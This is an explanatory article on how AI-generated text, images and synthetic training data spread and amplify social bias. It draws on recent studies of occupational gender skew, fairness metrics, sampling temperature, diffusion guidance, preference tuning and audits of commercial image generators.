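# How synthetic data and AI-generated content spread bias and discrimination

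## What synthetic data is and how a bias can pass through it

Synthetic data is output from a computer model that is used as data, for example to train another model or to stand in for records too private to share. The same kinds of model also produce everyday text and images, some of which end up in datasets without anyone having planned it. Researchers have found that the output often represents social groups unevenly, with some groups hardly appearing and others appearing mostly in stereotyped roles. A model trained on this material may learn the same unevenness, and decisions about people may then reflect it. People often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that the output is skewed, that the skew passes to whatever uses the output, and that the skew grows as it passes.

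### The case of the male nurse

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, write short stories about workers in fifteen occupations. In one part of the study, the prompt left the worker's gender open, and a second model then labelled each worker male, female or neither. Other things being equal, the odds of being labelled female were 7.4 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

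Texts like these may go up on staff pages and profile sites, where someone who needs biographies could easily collect them. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 biographies by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with something like a name, followed by "is a" and a job title. Machine-written biographies were presumably rare in those pages, which dated from 2014 to 2018, but the same filter would not exclude them today.

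The last step is training. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied it in a controlled experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. They first trained the model on 27,752 human-written biographies from the *Bias in Bios* collection, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. Then they had it write new biographies in two ways and trained on those. In few-shot generation, the model was given three human biographies from a profession and wrote another. In seeded generation, it was given the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human biography and finished it. To test the model, they gave it human-written biographies it had not seen before and had it choose between the right profession and a related one, such as physician for nurses.

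After training on the human biographies, the model classified male nurses correctly 8.75 percentage points less often than female nurses. After one round of training on synthetic biographies, the gap was 18.8 points with few-shot biographies and 7.0 points, slightly smaller than with the human ones, with seeded biographies. After five rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, the gap was 28.7 points with few-shot biographies and 42.8 points with seeded ones.

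These numbers vary widely, so no single one is reliable on its own. In another seeded series, which restarted training from scratch each round, the shortfall ranged from 8 to 49 points and ended at 11.7. Men make up only about 9% of the nurses in the test biographies, so the rate for men is based on comparatively few people. The skewed stories came from OLMo 3 and the failing classifier from Qwen, so the link between them is an assumption, though a plausible one.

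Male nurses probably lose out because a model that learns from text treats every word as evidence. If "she" appears near nursing vocabulary in nearly every example, "she" becomes a clue for *nurse*, and a man's biography lacks that clue. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on three older types of occupation classifier. When they removed first names and swapped gendered words for their opposites, leaving everything else unchanged, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. Deleting the names and pronouns altogether narrowed the differences between men and women but did not eliminate them. A separate classifier could still guess the person's gender from the remaining words 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so a bias can pass through text that contains no "he" or "she".

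### Generators, generated content and synthetic data

A *generator* is any model that produces text, images or records. Its output is *generated content*, which becomes *synthetic data* once someone uses it as data.

That is broader than some technical definitions. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) reserves the term for the output of a model fitted to real data in order to mimic some part of that data's distribution, which excludes physics simulations and hand-written formulas. Such output can replace confidential records, enlarge a dataset with too few members of a minority, carry data over from one setting to another, simulate conditions nobody has observed yet, or correct an unfair dataset. The paper's list of uses ends with the answers that ChatGPT and similar systems give to prompts, but includes them only tentatively, because a person who types a prompt wants one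 or a few good samples rather than a dataset. Once a crawler has collected a million such answers, however, their original purpose makes no difference to a model trained on them.

A developer who generates data on purpose knows which generator and prompts produced it, and how much of the training set it fills. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) could therefore vary the generated share to see what changed. It writes the training set as $D = D_0 \cup D_a$, where $D_0$ is the original data and $D_a$ is the generated data, and sets the generated share $\gamma = |D_a|/|D|$ to 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50%. When a crawler collects the data, nobody knows $\gamma$, and $D_a$ may come from dozens of different generators.

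The same paper introduced the term *bias inheritance*, which its authors use for both the spreading and the growth of a bias when a model trains on generated data. It is cleaner to split the two. Inheritance is then the passing of a bias from synthetic data to the model that learns from it, and *bias amplification* means that a model's output is more skewed than the data it learned from. A model can inherit a bias without amplifying it. (Both differ from model collapse, the loss of rare cases and then of quality when models train repeatedly on generated data.)

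### Three routes from output to effect

The male nurse example shows how bias can spread through training data. Generated content can also go straight into documents that people use to judge someone, such as a biography or a letter of reference. De-Arteaga and colleagues noted in 2019 that recruiters, and automated systems for advertising jobs and finding candidates, already used people's online profiles. If a generator describes a woman in vaguer terms than it would a man, her profile can put her at a disadvantage even if no model is ever trained on it.

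Bias can also reach people who only see a system's output. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that when systems associate leadership disproportionately with some groups, they can affect which aspirations people form, beyond any stereotype they reinforce.

Each route needs its own kind of evidence: training and testing a model for training data, comparing decisions for documents, and experiments on people for human judgement. The routes can also feed each other, because the people hired this year are the ones whose biographies can be collected next year. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated a version of this in which the candidates in each round were those the classifier had got right in the round before. The share of the gender that started in the minority kept shrinking. This result comes from a simulation with a fixed rule, not from observing a labour market.

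### Harm to a group's image and harm to its chances

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of harm, as most of the field now does. An *allocative* harm (the paper's term is "allocational") arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or services, unfairly between groups. A *representational* harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists.

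A thousand stories without a male nurse would be a representational harm even if no employer read them. If a recruiter's search tool files a male nurse under "physician" and he misses a vacancy, the harm is allocative. The misfiling alone falls somewhere between the two. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, lists a separate category that fits it, quality-of-service harm, in which a system works well for one group and poorly for others.

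*From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) separates groups that do not appear at all from groups that appear under the symbols of another, usually dominant, group. For example, a request for a wedding in one tradition might return the dress and rites of another. The paper uses *erasure* only for the second case, while other writers use it for both. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as things a system does with language, and locates the harm in their effects on the world. As *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) records, it also finds erasure especially hard to identify because it often consists of something missing. Noticing that something is missing requires some idea of what should be there.

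Showing allocative harm, such as lost jobs, takes more evidence than a count of stereotypes. Yet papers on bias in language technology often treat representational harm as an early sign of allocative harm and go no further. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 of these papers and found that 30 gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The rest mostly imagined a downstream effect, typically on the filtering of CVs.

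### Skewed compared with what?

A *skew* is a measured difference between how groups appear or fare in the output and a stated baseline. Three baselines are common, and they can give completely different results. Suppose a generator writes 100 biographies of architects, 40 of them about women. These figures and the others in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Skew of the output |
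|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | none |
| Real-world workforce | 30% | 10 points towards women |
| Equal shares | 50% | 10 points against women |

The output is the same in every row. Someone who reports only that "the model is biased against women" is using the bottom row, and someone who reports that it over-represents women is using the middle one.

Real results also show this pattern. Gadhia and colleagues compared OLMo 3's stories with US labour figures for 2025 and found that the model made workers female more often than they are in reality in all but the most male-dominated occupations. In the data used to fine-tune the model on example instructions and answers, however, most of the fifteen occupations appeared mainly in connection with men. Reporting only that the model overrepresented women would miss that the old stereotypes persisted throughout, with carpenters and mechanics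 still the least likely to be women.

The training data is the right baseline for measuring how a model changed the patterns it learned from, and it is the only one of the three baselines that can show amplification. It does not show whether those patterns were fair. A language model is also trained in several stages on different data, so there is no single training set to compare against.

Real-world figures are less objective than they look, because somebody has to choose the country, the year and the category. For "entrepreneur", Gadhia and colleagues had to use the official category "managers, all other". The US figures count only men and women, so the comparison leaves out non-binary people. Gadhia and colleagues call the labour figures a reference point and not a target, which seems right. Engelmann and Susser go further and argue that accuracy is the wrong standard for many depictions,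 because the boundaries of social groups are contested, it is unclear who has the authority to decide what counts as misrepresentation, and an accurate picture can still help to keep a harmful hierarchy in place. If nine in ten nurses are women, a generator that matches that figure has made no statistical error, but a boy who only ever sees female nurses may still conclude that nursing is not a job for men.

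Using equal shares avoids copying an unequal world, but it is openly a value judgement and may give a false picture to someone who wants to know what the profession looks like.

### The equal opportunity gap

Counting who appears will not do for a system that sorts people. For that, researchers often use the *equal opportunity gap*, the difference between groups in how often a system recognises a correct positive case. Say 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job, and a screening tool recognises 75 of the men and 60 of the women. The gap is 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points. In symbols, with $Y = 1$ for a person who really is qualified and $\hat{Y} = 1$ for a person the system marks as qualified,

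$$\text{gap} = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{man},\, Y=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{woman},\, Y=1).$$

The male-nurse figures above are gaps of this kind. They are negative when written in this order because men were the ones the model missed.

The idea comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In its lending example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The paper proposes this as an alternative to *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates across whole groups. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving reliable applicants from one group and carelessly chosen applicants from the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfectly accurate predictor if the groups repay at different rates.

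In the *Bias in Bios* test data, 14.6% of the surgeons were women, and one classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 such surgeons, it would find about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women, so women's share would fall from 14.6% of all the surgeons to 11.6% of those found.

The measure leaves out people whom the system wrongly marks as qualified (a stricter criterion in the same paper, *equalized odds*, covers them too). It also relies on the existing label "qualified", so if past prejudice determined who earned that label, the process can be unfair even when the gap is zero.

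### A skew is not yet unlawful discrimination

None of these numbers settles a legal question. Discrimination law generally concerns protected characteristics in particular areas of life, such as employment or credit. It covers treating a person worse because of such a characteristic, and applying a general practice that puts one group at a disadvantage, though it often allows such a practice if there is a good enough justification. The details differ from country to country. A folder of generated pictures in which every surgeon is a man is skewed relative to equal shares, but the people in it are not real applicants for jobs or credit.

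Even where there is a decision to examine, different fairness statistics can give conflicting results. Under the 80% rule, a test known from the legal literature, a tool fails if one group's rate of favourable decisions is below four fifths of another's. If 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified, a tool that accepts half of the qualified people in each group and nobody else takes 30 men and 20 women. Its equal opportunity gap is zero because it accepts qualified men and women at the same rate, but it fails the 80% rule because 20 is only two thirds of 30.

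Hardt and colleagues proved a more general limit. Two systems can produce identical tables of groups, decisions and outcomes even though one relies on a stand-in for group membership and the other on something actually relevant to the outcome. No test based only on the table can distinguish them. That requires knowing how the system reached its decisions and what its inputs mean.

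## Why generators exaggerate patterns in their training data

A model can learn a pattern accurately and still exaggerate it in its output. If 70% of the engineers in the training text are men, training pushes a language model towards probabilities of roughly 70 to 30. Developers then usually tune the model on people's preferences. When the model is used, software picks words from its probabilities or, in an image generator, steers the picture towards the prompt. Any of these steps can turn 70/30 into 85/15 or even 100/0, though some can also reduce the imbalance.

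### Temperature and the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called *temperature*, written $T$, changes the odds before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

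Suppose the next word in a story about an engineer can only be "he" or "she", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At $T = 1$ these stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ they are squared to 0.49 and 0.09, then rescaled to about 0.84 and 0.16. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of "he" approaches 1. Always picking the likeliest word has the same effect, so the engineer would be male in all of a thousand such stories, even though the model had learned a 70/30 split.

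| Temperature | Engineer, he/she | Nurse, she/he |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60/40 | 76/24 |
| 1 (as learned) | 70/30 | 91/9 |
| 0.5 | 84/16 | 99/1 |
| Near 0 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

The nurse column starts from 9% men, their approximate share of the nurses in the *Bias in Bios* test biographies. Low temperature shrinks a small minority's share by the largest proportion. At $T = 0.5$, female engineers lose about half their share and male nurses lose almost nine tenths of theirs. Another common setting, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely words whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 90%. In the nurse example, "she" already has a probability of 91%, so the generator never picks "he".

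One sampled word can determine how a whole document describes a person, because the model generates each later word based on the words already written. Once it has written "he", it will rarely write "she" about the same person.

Sharpening favours the likeliest *word*, though, which need not belong to the likeliest *group*. In a story, the choice of name often settles a character's gender. If 70 men's names have a probability of 1% each and three women's names have 10% each, sampling at $T = 0.5$ raises the women's share from 30% to about 81%. These numbers are invented, but language models do use some names especially often: *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) mentions "Elara" for the Gemma models and "Elias" for some others. So a text generator can exaggerate a pattern in its training data and still over-represent the group that was in the minority there.

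### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion, a widely studied image generator, is a *diffusion model*, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. During training, the developers' software takes a picture $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so $x_t$ goes from an almost clean picture to almost pure noise. A neural network receives $x_t$ and learns to predict the noise in it.

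Generation reverses this process. The software starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and a procedure called the *sampler* removes some of it. These two steps repeat anywhere from a few times to a thousand. Broad features such as layout and large areas of colour tend to appear early, and fine detail comes last.

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the network uses at every step to fit the picture to the prompt. The network estimates the noise differently for "a lawyer" than for "a nurse", so the picture develops differently.

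Conditioning alone often gives pictures that fit the prompt only loosely, so most systems add *classifier-free guidance*. Developers blank out the prompt in some of the training examples, which teaches the same network to remove noise without one. At generation time the network makes both estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

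$$\tilde{s}(x; y) = s(x; y) + w\,\bigl(s(x; y) - s(x; \varnothing)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the direction of change that would make the picture $x$ more probable, $y$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ means no prompt, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. At $w = 0$, the picture follows the prompt without extra guidance. Much software uses $1 + w$ as the guidance scale, so a common Stable Diffusion setting of 7.5 means $w = 6.5$.

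### Why guidance favours typical pictures

The direction $s$ is the slope of a log probability, and adding logs amounts to multiplying probabilities. The formula therefore pushes towards pictures for which this product is large:

$$p(x \mid y)\left(\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}\right)^{w}$$

The fraction measures how much more common a picture is under the prompt than in the training data overall. Suppose men appear in 70% of the pictures of lawyers and in half of all pictures. The fraction is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a man and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a woman. At $w = 1$, multiplying each share by its fraction gives 0.98 and 0.18, which rescale to 84/16, the same split that a temperature of 0.5 produced for the engineers. At $w = 2$ the split is 93/7, and at $w = 6.5$ it is more than 99 to 1.

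Real samplers do not follow this arithmetic exactly, because guidance acts on noisy versions of the picture at every step, but researchers expect an effect in the same direction. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) describes strong guidance as steering pictures towards the average of a category, which is often its stereotype.

The formula implies that guidance exaggerates whatever sets a category apart from the rest of the data, which is often, but not necessarily, the look of the category's majority. If men also made up 70% of *all* the pictures, the fraction would be 1 for everyone and guidance would not change the 70/30 split. A result in the same paper fits this reading. The researchers trained a model on handwritten digits in which each digit from 0 to 9 usually had its own colour, and then applied very strong guidance. The colours of 0 to 5, which were pure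 colours such as red and green, became more dominant. The colours of 6 to 9 faded, and the grey that belonged to 9 disappeared. Grey is close to the average of all the colours, so guidance pushed the 9s away from it, even though it was by far the most common colour for a 9.

### The same model with different settings

Roos and colleagues tested how much of a model's bias depends on the sampler. They trained models, then changed only the settings used to generate pictures.

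Their simplest datasets were coloured digits, in versions with one background colour or two. They also used BFFHQ, face photographs selected so that 95% of the people labelled "young" are female and 95% of those labelled "old" are male. One set of runs used a version with 99.5%. Finally, they prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1, as released, with "A portrait photo of a lawyer". Their measure, $\rho$, is the share of pictures that match the dominant pairing, such as an old man or a male lawyer. They used software to identify the colours in the digit images and a vision-language model to classify whether the person in each face image was male.

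Stronger guidance raised $\rho$ in the face model and in a digit model with only two digits, where the colour problem does not arise. With weak guidance and few steps, $\rho$ fell below its level in the training data, so by the definition used here the model reduced the bias. With strong guidance, the same trained model raised $\rho$ above that level and amplified the bias.

The number of steps mattered too. The researchers ran Stable Diffusion with between 6 and 250 steps. As the steps increased, the share of male lawyers rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%. Scores on an automatic measure of picture quality levelled off early, while the male share kept rising. The results for the highest step counts are the least certain because each is based on fewer than 1,000 usable pictures. In one of the digit experiments, changing only the number of steps raised the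 matching share from 46% to 74%.

Some samplers also inject fresh random noise along the way. More fresh noise made the digits more stereotyped, although Roos and colleagues had expected departures from a fixed path to produce more rare pictures. Their explanation is that most paths from noise to picture end in a typical result, so a random jump usually lands on one of those paths. Using few steps has the opposite effect, they suggest, because the calculation is cruder and its early errors throw some pictures off the typical path. This remains a hypothesis, and the results are not fully consistent. In the small models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, while in Stable Diffusion it mattered even without fresh noise.

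The timing of the noise also mattered, at least for the digits. Noise added at the very beginning or the very end had almost no effect on the colours, because nothing had settled yet at the beginning and only details were left by the end.

These results make it hard to give a single figure for an image generator's bias, because the figure depends on settings that studies do not always report. Roos and colleagues suggest that images generated with a very large number of steps come closest to what the model learned. That may be right in theory, but users see the images that a product's default settings produce.

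In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much image models change the proportions in their training data when they run without prompts or guidance. They trained models on celebrity faces and on photographs of clothes, then compared how often each labelled attribute appeared in the real and generated pictures. For clear-cut attributes, the average change was 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, it was 3.25 and 4.73 points. Part of this larger change probably comes from the classifier used to detect the attributes. When many pictures are close to its dividing line, a slight difference in appearance moves a lot of them across it.

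The averages ignore direction, so they do not show that anything became more stereotyped. They do suggest that a well-trained diffusion model copies proportions fairly closely without guidance or other steering, which makes these the more likely causes of large distortions. Model size also has some effect, since a smaller diffusion model distorted the proportions much more, even though its pictures were only slightly worse.

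### When the prompts do not resemble the captions

A researcher has to compare a deployed image generator's pictures with its training data to show amplification, and can easily pick the wrong part of that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar raised this problem in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation considerably, but its training captions were detailed and often mentioned the person's gender, while the test prompts were short and neutral.

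In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 pictures of engineers, 700 show men and 300 show women. Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected, so suppose 200 of the women's captions include "woman" or "female" and only 100 of the men's include "man" or "male". That leaves 700 neutral captions, 600 of them for pictures of men. A model that copied its data perfectly would therefore show men in 86% of its pictures for the neutral prompt "an engineer". Someone who compared this with the 70% in the full training set would report 16 percentage points of amplification, even though the model had not amplified the imbalance in its data.

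According to Roos and colleagues' summary, allowing for the mismatch removed much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion, but not all of it. Guidance could plausibly explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues point out a weakness in the correction. The study found its training pictures by searching captions for keywords, which can miss relevant pictures whose captions lack those words.

The objection disputes the cause of the skew, but a user who types "an engineer" still gets 86% men. It does change the remedy, since a developer could rewrite captions to mention gender equally often for everyone, while adjusting the sampler would not address the cause. It also limits what the lawyer experiment can show. Roos and colleagues did not match captions to prompts, which is laborious, so they can say that the male share rose with the number of steps but not whether it exceeded the share in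 the training data.

### What tuning on human preferences does to variety

A model that has had only its main training, called a base model, can continue text or draw pictures, but its output often isn't what the user wants. Developers then train it further on example instructions and answers, and usually on judgements about which of two outputs is better. This further training makes the model more useful but also tends to make its output more repetitive.

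In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. They repeated the request 200 times at a temperature of 1, and it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, the answers switched to B, so the instruction did have an effect. When they asked the model in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

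Raising the temperature cannot correct this exaggeration. On some of the tasks, the two leading answers were 14 apart on a natural-log scale, which means odds of about 1.2 million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

To find the source of the collapse, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They measured the distance between the requested and the actual distribution on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences, and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra training alone does not explain the increase, because a version of another model, Qwen2.5, that had received trillions of additional tokens without instructions did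 slightly better than its base model.

So preference tuning accounts for a good part of the loss here, and training on example answers accounts for nearly as much. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which training on examples preserved the diversity of answers and preference tuning reduced it. Both findings may be right, because the first study measured how closely answers matched a requested distribution, while Liu measured how much their meanings varied.

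A common explanation for the effect of preferences is *typicality bias*: as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the people who compare outputs systematically prefer familiar text. In an idealised case, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature. Preference tuning usually raises a reward $r(y)$ for each output $y$ while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities $\pi_0(y)$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best solution is

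$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now let the judges' liking for the familiar add $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$ to the reward. Then, for outputs that are equally good otherwise,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, the tuned model squares the old probabilities, and 70/30 becomes 84/16 again. This time the change is inside the model, so users get the sharpened distribution even at temperature 1. Typicality is only one possible cause of this sharpening. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists others and notes that preference learning also combines the preferences of judges who disagree.

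None of this evidence is directly about gender or race, but Jang and colleagues also ran a test closer to social groups. They described people to GPT-4o by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had it answer opinion polls as each person. They repeated some combinations of person and question 50 times, and for 57% of these GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Real people who fit the same description disagree with one another, and a population simulated this way loses that disagreement.

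Evidence on images is more direct. Here the judgements usually train a *reward model*, a program that scores how good a picture is for a given prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models on sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. Men's faces scored higher for male-dominated occupations, and women's faces scored higher for female-dominated ones. The programs were in effect scoring how typical the person looked as well as how good the picture was.

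The researchers then used the scores to improve pictures. They started from noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman for the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and had software adjust the noise to raise the score. With a reward model called HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that started with a non-White person ended with a person classified as White. With ImageReward, 76.1% did. Pictures of White people almost always stayed that way. With a third model, PickScore, optimisation also made pictures sexually suggestive or explicit more often, by an average of 19% for women and 7% for men. Some of the measured shift in race could come from features that only CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associates with White faces, because CLIP was the starting point for HPS and also helped to classify the people by race.

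That experiment optimised single pictures. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a video generator on the scores, using three reward models in turn, and compared the results with the untuned version. Each prompt described a person doing one of 42 everyday activities, such as baking or reading.

| Version of the generator | Men among the people shown | Chance that two videos show different ethnic groups |
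|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% | 14.3% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 96% | 12.6% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 61% | 9.8% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 69% | 14.7% |

Tuning had mixed effects. HPSv2.0 strongly favoured pictures of men, and the generator tuned on it produced more of them. The other two slightly favoured women, and tuning on either one brought the output much closer to equal shares of men and women. Ethnic variety was very low before tuning and fell further in two of the three cases, including the one with the best gender balance.

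Cai and colleagues confirmed that the reward model was responsible by training two of their own, one to always prefer men and the other to always prefer women. The first raised the men's share to about 98% and the second lowered it to about 65%. Men stayed in the majority in every version, but preference tuning can reduce a skew as well as deepen it, depending largely on whose preferences, and for which pictures, the reward model was trained on.

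### Correcting the output without retraining

If the sampling process can create a skew, changing that process should be able to reduce one. For text, the findings of Jang and colleagues suggest a method that takes little computation, in which the model states the distribution once and ordinary software draws from it. On the opinion polls, asking for the distribution directly reduced the distance between the model's results and the real survey results from 0.46 to 0.22. Some image products instead rewrite the prompt without showing the user. Researchers have also tried changing the noise removal itself.

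Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) take the last approach in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*. Their method first makes a quick preview of each picture and assigns it a target, so that the batch should be half men and half women, or a third each Asian, Black and White people. During generation, it repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like, uses CLIP to compare that estimate with the target, and adjusts the prompt's embedding accordingly, while also checking that the picture still fits the profession. It does this between 10% and 50% of the way through the steps, when the estimate is clear enough to judge but the person's appearance can still change.

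They tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with six professions, including CEO, nurse and taxi driver. On a measure of imbalance where 0 means equal shares, the gender score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 and the race score from 0.63 to 0.15. LightFair, one of the strongest earlier methods in the comparison, scored 0.33 for gender and 0.40 for race.

The effect on image quality is less clear. The main measure, FID, compares generated pictures statistically with real ones, and lower scores are better. FID improved from 259 to 226 in the gender test and to 229 in the race test. But the real pictures came from FairFace, a collection assembled to be balanced by race, so a more balanced set of generated faces may score better for that reason alone. With a slightly different prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the profession, FID worsened from 275 to 304 for gender and 307 for race, and the pictures matched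 the prompt slightly less well. The size of that decline is uncertain because the "before" figures in this comparison are identical to those the paper reports for an older version of Stable Diffusion.

With this method, generating a picture took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2 and needed almost three times the memory. That may be acceptable for someone preparing a few hundred pictures for a textbook, but a service that produces millions a day would probably look for a method that needs less computing. Someone also has to choose the groups and their target shares in advance, and these tests covered only two genders and three racial categories.

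## Skewed images and text from deployed generators

People who audit a commercial generator enter prompts, count how often each group appears in the results, and compare the counts with equal shares or real-world figures. This can reveal a skew, but auditors seldom learn its cause because they usually cannot see the training data or change the sampler.

### Image generators since 2023

According to the summary in Gupta and Brown's *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew occupations according to historical stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues found the same year that white people and men dominated images of 150 occupations from Stable Diffusion and other models. Bloomberg also published a similar test of Stable Diffusion in 2023.

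Gupta and Brown tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion produce less skewed images. They chose 20 occupations, ten traditionally linked with men and ten with women. Each of four versions generated 100 pictures per occupation from five neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a" followed by the job title. Software called DeepFace labelled the person in each of the 8,000 pictures as a man or a woman, and the researchers compared the results with US labour figures for 2023.

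| Version of Stable Diffusion | Men in all pictures | Women's shortfall against the workforce, all 20 occupations | Women's shortfall, ten occupations linked with women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

In the labour figures, women's share averages almost exactly 50% across these 20 occupations, so a generator that matched the workforce would have drawn about as many women as men. All four versions drew far fewer women than that. They drew women more often in the jobs linked with women, but even there women were often a minority. In the XL version, 31% of the hair stylists were women, compared with 92% in the labour figures.

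Whether the newest version is fairer depends on the baseline. Version 3 Medium came closest to the workforce's gender split. But Gupta and Brown also found that its occupations were on average 29.1 points from an even split, about the same as version 1.5 at 28.9. Version 3 Medium generated more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

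The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The researchers had DeepFace return a label even when it could not find a face, and only one person checked its labels, on 50 pictures, agreeing with the labels on 48. They also generated every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, although Stable Diffusion XL was designed for 1,024 by 1,024, which may partly explain that model's poor result.

Today's commercial image generators differ in the gender they depict by default. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood on 28 January 2026. He entered four prompts with no details about the person, each followed by "photorealistic", and collected 400 pictures per prompt from each product, 3,200 in all. DeepFace again labelled the pictures.

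| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Pooling the two products gives 61.5% women, which looks like a mild skew but matches neither product. Balestri cites a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan that found a different, earlier default, in which Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

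The racial makeup of the images has changed less. DeepFace classified 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. In a separate measurement of skin colour, Gemini's people had a wider range of tones than GPT's and were darker on average. Balestri suggests that blush and other make-up on the women explain part of that difference. DeepFace may also misclassify some people as white, but it would have to do so very often to change the overall result.

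Image generators can also show more bias when they draw one person than when they draw a group. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) based 25 prompts on the lecture topics of four software engineering courses at leading US universities. One prompt, for example, asked for an engineer testing a project. GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 each drew every prompt ten times, and two people labelled the 500 pictures. Groups were generally diverse and balanced, but people shown alone were predominantly male and light-skinned. One possible reason is that a varied group can still include the kind of engineer the model draws most often. A lecturer who illustrates each slide with a generated picture of one person would show students mostly light-skinned men.

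*Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025) tested the image generators DALL-E and FLUX with German and English prompts about jobs, and recorded apparent age as well as gender and race. Of the people DALL-E drew, 82% looked younger than thirty, compared with 29% for FLUX. No one in FLUX's 819 science and technology pictures appeared Asian. The pictures included 35 other people of colour, 33 of them in response to English prompts and only two in response to German ones. Someone who prompts FLUX in German could therefore get a whiter set of scientists than someone who prompts it in English.

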